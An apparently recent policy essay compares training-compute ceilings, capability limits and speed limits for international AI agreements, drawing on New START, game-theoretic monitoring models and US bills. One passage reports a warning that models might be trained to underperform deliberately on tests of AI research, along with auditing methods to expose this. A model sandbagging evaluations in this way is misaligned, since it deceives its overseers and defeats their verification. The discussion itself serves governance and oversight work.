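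OpenAI's models show how much progress can come from outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

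Epoch AI finds that AI capabilities began to improve faster when developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning and the computation used to run models, all within a few months. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. A ceiling on pretraining alone would have missed most of these increases. The draft by Scher and colleagues would catch more because it counts reinforcement learning. Because the increases came so close together, it is hard to say how much of the gain in capabilities a ceiling on all training would have stopped.

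Distillation, or training a model on a larger model's output, can also move computation outside the count. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 operations, and training on them takes 6 × 10^22. A rule that counts only the computation that changes the new model's parameters would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

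### A shrinking time to respond

In Gan's November 2026 model, growth in computing capacity could undermine an agreement even if nobody cheats at first. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, and computing capacity doubles every six months. If one country secretly resumes development, the other has a limited time, called the response window, to find out and restart its own programme.

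A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. This is longer than its original lag because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because it has more chips to close the same capability gap.

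Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. If monitors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

In the baseline, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, which requires mw to be at least 0.383. A shorter window, w, therefore requires a higher m.

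Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 0.056. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

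| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, by which time the planned 36-month pause will end before a country that cheated could catch up. At double the cost, the countries never agree. The baseline date moves forward to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, or if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six.

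A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months. An agreement with that follower could not begin at the baseline cost.

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and for the resources that monitoring uses, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model is optimistic because it leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn and the false alarms they might raise. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three.

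The model could also overstate the threat. It counts the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes its frozen models. But in the baseline, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it moves much faster after the pause ends. How soon the follower overtakes it therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The assumption that computing capacity doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, is plausible but on the high side. You finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which implies a doubling about every seven and a half months for OpenAI. Both figures are for American companies' spending, and a country's total capacity could grow more slowly.

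The countries in Gan's model limit development but not chips. If a chip cap stopped their computing capacity from growing, the window in the model would stop shrinking. This large benefit should be weighed against the cap's higher cost. The protection would be incomplete, because better training methods could still speed up a secret programme.

### What governments gain by ignoring use

The usual case for a neutral limit is that it leaves less to argue about. Inspectors enforcing a chip cap do not have to identify what the chips are computing, so a hospital and an intelligence agency can both keep their work private. Developers also have no incentive to label a general model as a medical one, because the cap treats both the same.

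New START offers some support for this, since its bomber exemption caused a long dispute while missile payloads caused no comparable public dispute. But the missile rule was probably never applied to a conventional warhead, so it was tested less severely.

Simplicity could also help an agreement last. If a chip cap halved the cost of monitoring in Gan's baseline, cooperation would remain possible for about a year longer, even if computing capacity kept growing. However, governments could not detect secret training on permitted chips by counting chips alone, so those that also wanted to limit development would need another way to check for it.

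A training ceiling is more complicated than a chip cap because inspectors have to tell training from inference. But they don't have to decide whether a model is for medicine or weapons research, which is harder. The chip cap is the better design for a government that mainly fears unreliable inspections. A government that cares more about keeping existing services has reason to prefer the training ceiling and accept more monitoring.

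### Could governments keep a cap effective?

Governments could lower the threshold each year to match progress in training methods. After four years, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 at the threefold rate, but only to about 8 × 10^22 at the 1.9-fold rate. If governments scheduled the faster decline but efficiency followed the slower rate, the ceiling would be more than six times too low, and the opposite mistake would leave it too high by the same factor.

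The thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues can be adjusted, so they don't depend on a single forecast. But each change could start a new argument, since a lower ceiling would do less harm to the country with better training methods. That country would also have a reason to hide how good its methods were.

Falling thresholds would eventually cover equipment that is very hard to track. If the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s fell threefold a year, it would drop below a single chip after two and a half years, and at the slower rate it would take a little over four. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips or accept that small groups could train models that the agreement once prohibited.

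Separate quotas would address a different problem, which is that customers and research compete for the same chips. A government could let a developer use 70,000 of its 100,000 chips for customers, 20,000 for capability research and 10,000 for safety research. In Gan's example, this would protect services and double safety research while cutting capability research by 60 per cent.

Gan's simulations suggest that protecting safety research could substantially reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is assumed to be 80 per cent when two countries race at full speed, and it falls to 57 per cent if the leader raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent at its customers' expense. This result assumes that the race's winner ends the danger from both programmes. If the loser's programme remains dangerous, the chance is 99 per cent with or without the extra safety work.

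But with separate quotas, inspectors would again have to identify how computing power is used, which would be particularly difficult. Safety and capability research can both involve training models, so a power sensor may record the same activity for either. Inspectors would have to understand the purpose of an experiment, and a developer would have a reason to describe it as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, including its figures on computing use. That might work for a willing company, but a rival government would probably resist giving foreign inspectors the same access.

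A government could also try to slow improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. They describe the prohibition as narrowly targeted, but it would have to cover work on algorithms that could also make harmless models cheaper.

Counting computation would do little to enforce such a limit. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed can perform 10^19 operations, the size of the largest runs in Patel and Han's study, in seven hours. The draft requires permission only for runs a thousand times larger. Patel and Han also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data with such small runs. Enforcement would therefore depend on legal penalties, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

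Davidson's point about scale gives some reason to hope that a cap combined with research restrictions could work. If the most valuable methods work only in very large runs, a training ceiling would keep researchers from fully testing them as well as from using them. Methods that also work at small scale would remain available, and researchers would have a strong incentive to look for more of them.

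## Would limiting capability avoid the trade-off?

A limit on what AI models can do would spare most large harmless models, while a limit on computation would need exemptions to spare them. But inspectors have to infer a model's abilities from tests, whereas they can count chips, and the same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it. Rival governments would also still need to monitor each other's chips, because inspectors can test only the models they know about. The most practical designs use computation to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide what happens next.

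### How a capability limit works

An agreement that limits capability has to define an ability, choose a test for it, set a threshold and attach a consequence. Suppose the ability is breaking into computer systems without human help. The test might consist of 100 programs with security flaws on a sealed network, and the threshold might be 20 successful break-ins. A developer could not release a model that reached the threshold.

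This rule would let the hospitals train, test and use their medical model without the exemption they would need under Scher and colleagues' training ceiling, because a model trained on medical records probably could not break into computer systems.

A capability limit would still apply to developers with good intentions. The Institute for Progress notes that current models can design working virus genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. A model built for medicine could therefore fail a test for abilities useful in making biological weapons. New START's missile rule likewise applied regardless of the owner's purpose. But its inspectors could count reentry vehicles without removing their covers, while a capability test has to examine what the model can do.

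### Danger, general ability and speed

Governments could limit particular dangerous abilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as hazard levels for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories already do. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress comes closer to a ceiling on capability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

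A ceiling on general ability would apply even if nobody had shown that a model could do a particular kind of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Such a ceiling would allow a very large weather model because it can do only one thing, but might prohibit a general model that was also better at medicine.

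Regulators cannot test for superintelligence until someone has built it, so they would need an earlier warning sign. Members of the AI Futures Project suggest using the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues acknowledge in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that AI might already have passed more dangerous thresholds by the time people agreed that companies had reached this one.

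A limit on the rate of improvement delays new abilities, rather than forbidding them permanently, so that safety research and defences can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive made this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

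### Speed limits in current proposals

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to "inputs to the development of frontier models". These inputs include computation, so the centre could fall back on bounds on computation, which is easier to count than capability.

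Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, though.

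In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the US government to slow its own companies. They would start with the simplest and move to more demanding ones, choosing either the compute shares or the age limit.

| Option | What the government would require | What auditors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement in leading models, for example by using all computing capacity to serve customers | Whether any chips are doing other work |
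| Compute shares | For example, at least 70 per cent of capacity for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | How the company divides its capacity and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Age limit | AI research may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months | Whether a task counts as AI research |
| Risk threshold | For example, less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month | How likely a catastrophe is |

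The compute shares would leave 5 per cent of capacity for research on stronger models. On Gan's assumptions, cutting that share from 50 per cent to 5 per cent would slow research by about 68 per cent. The government would track the effect on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and adjust the shares.

Auditors would check that the company had published the results and most of the code, so they would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that used those chips to make its models stronger would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety research less useful, since companies might keep their best methods out of it.

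An age limit needs no capability test. It also tightens automatically when progress speeds up, because nine months of progress then puts the newest model further ahead of the one researchers may use. Anthropic has adopted a much milder version and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

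However, an age limit depends on use, because auditors must be able to recognise AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

They consider a risk threshold the best option in principle, because it would reward a company for choosing safer methods as well as for going slowly. But they call even their figure of 1 per cent "enormously high". If three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. The threshold also relies on assessors' opinions, so a government could favour one company through a lenient assessment and nobody could prove the bias. By contrast, a company that missed its required compute share would have broken a plain rule. Two rival governments would have even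 more reason to prefer the plain rule.

Governments would also have to agree on how to measure the speed of progress. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A speed limit based on Anthropic's tests might have required a slowdown that summer when one based on Epoch AI's tests would not have.

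The measuring period matters too. Suppose a limit allows a gain of 12 points a year, or one point a month, but any score could be wrong by two points. A month's permitted gain would be too small to detect. Regulators could measure the gain over a year, but by then a violation might be many months old.

Averaging over a long period can also obscure a short burst of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by an average of a little over 0.04 a year since 2022, even including the much faster fall after February 2026. That average would comply with a limit of 0.05 a year, even though the loss fell at three times the permitted rate in 2026.

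### Which score counts?

A model's score on a capability test can vary with the setup, which is the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

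Suppose an agreement set a ceiling of 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would comply on the standard setup but exceed the limit on the adapted one, where it achieved a perfect score. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. A rule based on standard scores would therefore prohibit Fable 5.2 and allow Astra. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but an agreement that used a test of hacking or biology would also have to specify the setup.

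The agreement would also have to specify how many attempts a model gets, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that breaks into a system one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but it would score only 10 per cent under a rule that uses the average success rate.

### Loaded warheads or possible ones?

New START counted the warheads loaded on each missile, while START generally counted the largest number tested on that type of missile. A capability test looks more like a New START inspection, because it records what one system does on one day with the tools it has. Counted this way, Astra's capability with the standard setup is 70.3.

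The danger, however, depends on what someone could get the model to do. A rule modelled on START would count every copy of Astra as 100, whatever setup its owner used. Such a rule is probably the better guide for AI, since a user can add software to a model much faster than a crew can add reentry vehicles to a missile.

START's approach would fit AI less well in one respect, because a model's best score shows only the minimum it can do, and a better setup may later raise that score. By contrast, the number of reentry vehicles tested on a missile was a reasonable estimate of the most it would carry. A government that wanted to load more would probably have flown the missile that way first, and the other side could have watched.

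Counting what a model could be made to do would also bring back some of the burden on harmless uses that a capability limit is supposed to avoid. A hospital that used a general model only to summarise patients' notes would have to treat it as a hacking tool if a specialist had made it work as one.

### What a test can miss

Developers usually learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. With a training ceiling, they know in advance when to stop, but with a capability ceiling they may discover a violation only when the forbidden model already exists and someone could steal or copy it. Testing during training would help if the developer left a margin. If a score could rise by ten points between tests and the ceiling was 75, the developer would have to stop at 65.

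A model that passes a capability test can become more capable later if its owner connects it to a search engine, lets it reason for longer or trains it further on a narrow task. An agreement would have to require a new test after such changes, but it could do little about changes that users make to models they have downloaded.

A model may also perform below its ability. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might train models to do badly on tests of AI research so they could keep developing faster. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to bring out a hidden ability, and could use AI to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Lifland and colleagues think these checks would probably work, but both require deep access to the company, which a rival government would be reluctant to give.

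### Testing another country's model

To trust a foreign evaluation, a government must know that the tester used the right model and an effective test. Both sides must also be able to protect their secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that could run only software both countries had approved. The environment could confirm that the model's code and parameters were the same in the test as in normal use, so a country could not submit a weakened copy. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but the protection may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

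Another difficulty with joint approval is that a government that examines a test beforehand can prepare its model to pass. By contrast, examining New START's neutron detectors beforehand did not let a host change how many neutrons a warhead gave off. The two sides might approve the testing software but keep the questions sealed until the day of the test, though the host would then have to trust that no question would lead the model to reveal the host's secrets.

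*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a similar contrast with nuclear arms. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell them apart. There is no comparable physical measurement of a model's ability to cause harm. Researchers are learning to interpret models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

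Even if a test is perfectly secure, a rival could use a country's score for cyberattacks to judge how good its cyber weapons might be. Military devices would be especially difficult. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons.

Governments would also have to look for models that nobody had declared. Baker and colleagues find that much of the verification work is the same for any rule on models, because inspectors must establish which models, data and code a country used, and account for its large data centres. A capability limit therefore requires the same chip monitoring as a training ceiling, plus a capability test. They also point out that confirming that a model scores below the limit does not show that the limit prevents the danger.

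### Using computation to choose what to test

Nobody could thoroughly test every AI system, so most capability rules need some way to choose which ones to test. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, sorted systems first by computation and then by capability. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill placed a system in a middle tier if its final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP. The system moved to a higher tier if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were close to the most advanced available.

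The hospitals' medical model would cross the 10^24 threshold, but it could stay in the middle tier if it had no dangerous ability. The middle tier would be a much smaller burden than a ban. The weakness is that a small distilled model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with part of this problem. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Equally capable models would therefore have been covered even if better training methods let developers use less compute. But developers would have had to predict performance before training. They could have claimed an exemption by arguing that a new model would be weaker than an existing one that clearly lacked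 hazardous abilities. This would have helped with ordinary models but not with the most advanced ones.

A newer California bill, SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, combines a computation threshold with limits on the pace of AI research. The largest developers would have to keep their research on leading models below a certain share of their computing capacity, and wait for a certain period before using a new model in that research. Both rules would start in April 2027 and cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill leaves the share and the waiting period blank.

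Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the sponsors of SB 27, support the bill but want to remove or revise its exemption for smaller models (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). They think a newly trained model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. A company could therefore automate its research with small new models and barely slow down. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its operations, and it requires no independent check of the reported shares until October 2028.

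These hybrids work best where one government can demand a test and revise the trigger as methods improve, but they still let a developer train a dangerous model before anyone tests it. A stricter version could require tests of models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP and prohibit training above, say, 10^26 FLOP. Most harmless projects would then face only a test, and developers could not train the largest and least predictable models.

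Two rival governments could probably agree more easily on which models had crossed the computation threshold than on what the tests showed. They would therefore have to decide in advance whether a model stays legal while they dispute its test results. If it does, its owner can keep using it during the dispute, as the United States kept its converted bombers out of New START's count. If the model is illegal until both governments accept the results, either one can block the other's harmless models by refusing to accept them.

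## Could New START's rule bind a future AI agreement?

New START's counting rule has no legal force over AI, because the treaty covered only missiles and bombers and expired in February 2026. The rule could still serve as a precedent, but the most detailed draft of an AI agreement cites New START only on other points. Whether a similar limit would restrain a government that wanted to exceed it depends mostly on politics. Russia stopped cooperating with New START in 2023, but there is little sign that the rule for counting conventional warheads caused that or the treaty's expiry.

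### Why the treaty creates no duty about AI

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Under Article 26, a treaty binds its parties while it is in force. When a treaty ends, Article 70 releases them from any further duty to carry it out, unless they have agreed otherwise. New START ended on 5 February 2026, so even its parties, the United States and Russia, no longer have to count conventional warheads on missiles.

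New START would not cover AI even if it were still in force. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments must read a treaty's terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and the ordinary meaning of "ballistic missile" does not include computer chips. The treaty would not bind China in any case, because under Article 34 a treaty cannot create obligations for a country without its consent.

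A treaty rule can become customary law and bind other countries, but only if many states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Only two governments followed New START's counting rule, for fifteen years, under a treaty with an end date. They had also changed how they counted in 2002 and again in 2010, which suggests that they saw each version as something they had negotiated rather than something the law already required. An AI agreement could copy the rule, but the duty would then come from the new agreement and bind only the countries that joined it.

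### Which treaties do drafters cite?

Scher and colleagues list precedents for almost every article of their draft. For the ceiling on training, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the 1991 START treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The START and naval treaties are precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. For the register of chips, they cite the naval treaty's inventories of ships. For watching chip factories, they cite the INF Treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant.

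They cite New START twice, once because it left verification to the two governments and once because each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. They do not cite its rule on conventional warheads, although part of their draft resembles it. The executive council in their draft could limit how many AI chips are produced each year, so that no country could stockpile them for a quick race after leaving the agreement. This limit would apply whatever the chips were for. The precedents they give for the article containing this limit concern inspections and export bans.

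*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The arms-control treaties it lists as sources of lessons are the INF Treaty, START and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. It does not mention New START's rule on conventional warheads. The closest work in the review is Hickey (2024), which concludes from the INF Treaty that inspectors will need better ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. New START's missile rule offers a different lesson, because under it inspectors did not have to tell conventional warheads from nuclear ones.

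The rule has likely been neglected partly because it probably never counted a conventional warhead, which leaves little experience to cite. Scher and colleagues also caution that a precedent shows governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. By that standard, New START is good evidence that two rivals can agree to ignore what kind of warhead a missile carries, but weak evidence about what happens when one of them wants to carry more.

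### How New START ended

On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Johnson explains in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that the treaty let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but had no provision for suspension. Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances. The article requires a change that the parties did not foresee, that undermines an essential basis of their consent, and that radically transforms what they still have to do. The United States called the suspension illegal, but the treaty gave no court the power to settle the question.

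Article 62 could cause similar trouble for an AI agreement, because a government might argue that a new training method had fundamentally changed the circumstances since it signed. Drafters could weaken that argument by stating in the text that they expect training to become cheaper.

Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. But after the American countermeasures, neither side could use the treaty's verification measures to check the other, and Johnson describes the treaty from then on as "de facto defunct", though legally valid. This affected the warhead limit most, because satellites cannot count the reentry vehicles inside a missile.

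The treaty then expired on schedule in February 2026. It allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, so they needed either a new treaty or an informal promise to maintain its limits. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while they worked on a replacement.

Johnson had argued that the United States should do something similar. It would observe the limits on its own after the treaty expired, publish its totals and notify Russia of missile launches. It would continue even if Russia exceeded the limits, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. SALT II was a precedent, since the two countries largely kept to its limits in the early 1980s although the treaty never entered into force. The United States abandoned that policy in 1986.

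This time the United States did not accept the Russian offer. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that the two countries were holding no talks.

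On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but they did not agree on any limit. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, when they also expressed a wish for progress on disarmament. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

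### Was it the rule or the politics?

Nothing on the public record suggests that counting conventional warheads caused this outcome. Russia offered to keep the same limits, so it evidently found the counting rule acceptable. The United States demanded that another party be included, not that the counting rule change. The dispute over converted bombers and submarine tubes had not stopped Russia from extending the treaty in 2021.

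The end date did matter, because the limits would disappear if the governments did nothing. A treaty of unlimited duration lasts until a party leaves it, but this is only modest protection. The INF Treaty had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

The treaty's membership was also a problem. Johnson cites a 2023 Pentagon estimate that China would have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Even with a better counting rule, a shared ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would restrict the United States and Russia while leaving China room to grow.

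A limit restrains a government mainly through what other governments would do if it cheated, so a limit needs at least two governments that prefer mutual restraint to a race. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. A country that expects a lasting lead in AI may see no such reason to hold back.

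Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting their size. Even that might not attract the country that is ahead, since early warning mostly helps the one behind.

Changes to hardware can constrain a country for a while after a treaty ends. Eight months after New START expired, the United States had still not reopened its closed submarine tubes. A ceiling on training would have less lasting effect. If the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues lapsed, a company with 100,000 H100s could exceed it within hours.

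The type of limit would also affect how much governments could still check if inspections stopped, as they did under New START. One H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A rival could therefore keep estimating a country's large chip clusters from outside, much as it can count silos, but it would have far more trouble establishing what the chips were computing.

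The draft AI agreement is meant to make leaving difficult. It requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under New START. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still take military action if the departing country later tried to build superintelligence.

But a government determined to leave could refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licences. Either would constrain an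 unwilling government more directly than any counting rule, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use this power in an unrelated crisis.

### Who can change the number?

New START's limits were hard to change because an amendment needed the same approval as the treaty itself, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The Bilateral Consultative Commission could revise an inspection procedure but could not lower the warhead limit from 1,550 to 1,500.

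That was slow, but missiles also take years to build. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force. If governments lowered an AI ceiling this way, and the computation needed for a given model fell threefold a year, the ceiling would be 2.5 times too high when it took effect ten months later.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The same power covers the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. According to the commentary, any council member could also veto the technical body's rapid decisions, so either government might be able to cancel even a temporary change.

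The earlier version that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thirty-day power but spreads the final decision more widely.

| | Who could change the limit? | How soon? | Whose consent would a lasting change need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | The two governments, by amendment | After ratification | Both countries, including the US Senate |
| 2025 draft | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the council | At once | The United States and China, the council's first members |
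| Earlier version | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the council | At once | A majority of council members voting, if 24 hours of talks brought no consensus |

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP has a dangerous ability, and the head of the technical body lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 the same day. If one government refuses to approve the change, the old ceiling returns after thirty days. Developers still could not freely train such models, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run of that size. The government that wanted the lower ceiling could therefore block each run. This makes the other government's veto over the ceiling less dangerous, but the two governments could dispute every run.

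This speed would leave most countries with little say. In the 2025 draft, even amendments to the main text take effect once the council agrees, and other parties can only recommend them. In the earlier version, an amendment needs the acceptance of every party, or a recommendation from the council that no party rejects within 90 days. A country outside the council might reasonably hesitate to join an agreement that two rivals could rewrite without it. The US Senate, which approved fixed numbers in New START, would have to approve a number that an international official could change.

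A temporary power to lower a ceiling seems easier to defend than a power to raise one, since a mistake would hold developers back for only a month. The draft's condition about security risks already favours lowering. Drafters could also let the lower number stand until both governments agreed to raise it. That would protect better against a newly discovered danger, but one government and one official could then permanently change what two governments had agreed.

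Changing the number may not be enough either, because models can gain abilities without new training. Daley therefore wants governments and companies to test and revise monitoring methods in short cycles. Scientists spent two decades developing verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Is it a mistake to count AI at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI. The National Institute for Public Policy published their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing these phrases and that they edited it.

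Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons. The same model can switch from writing a legal brief to drafting a fraudulent email to helping design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think none of the things countries compete over, such as chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, is suited to inspections or ceilings. They also expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

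The example of the versatile model is a good argument against exempting some uses, but not against limiting chips. New START's negotiators solved a similar problem by counting every reentry vehicle. The policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer also requires governments to know where chips are, since export controls cannot work otherwise.

They can reply that a leaky export control can still slow a rival, while a leaky cap may fail altogether. They cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000, gathered in one place, could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about a month. Doubts about enforcement are therefore a stronger objection than the claim about categories. The general usefulness of AI also matters,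 but mainly because a neutral cap would restrict valuable uses.

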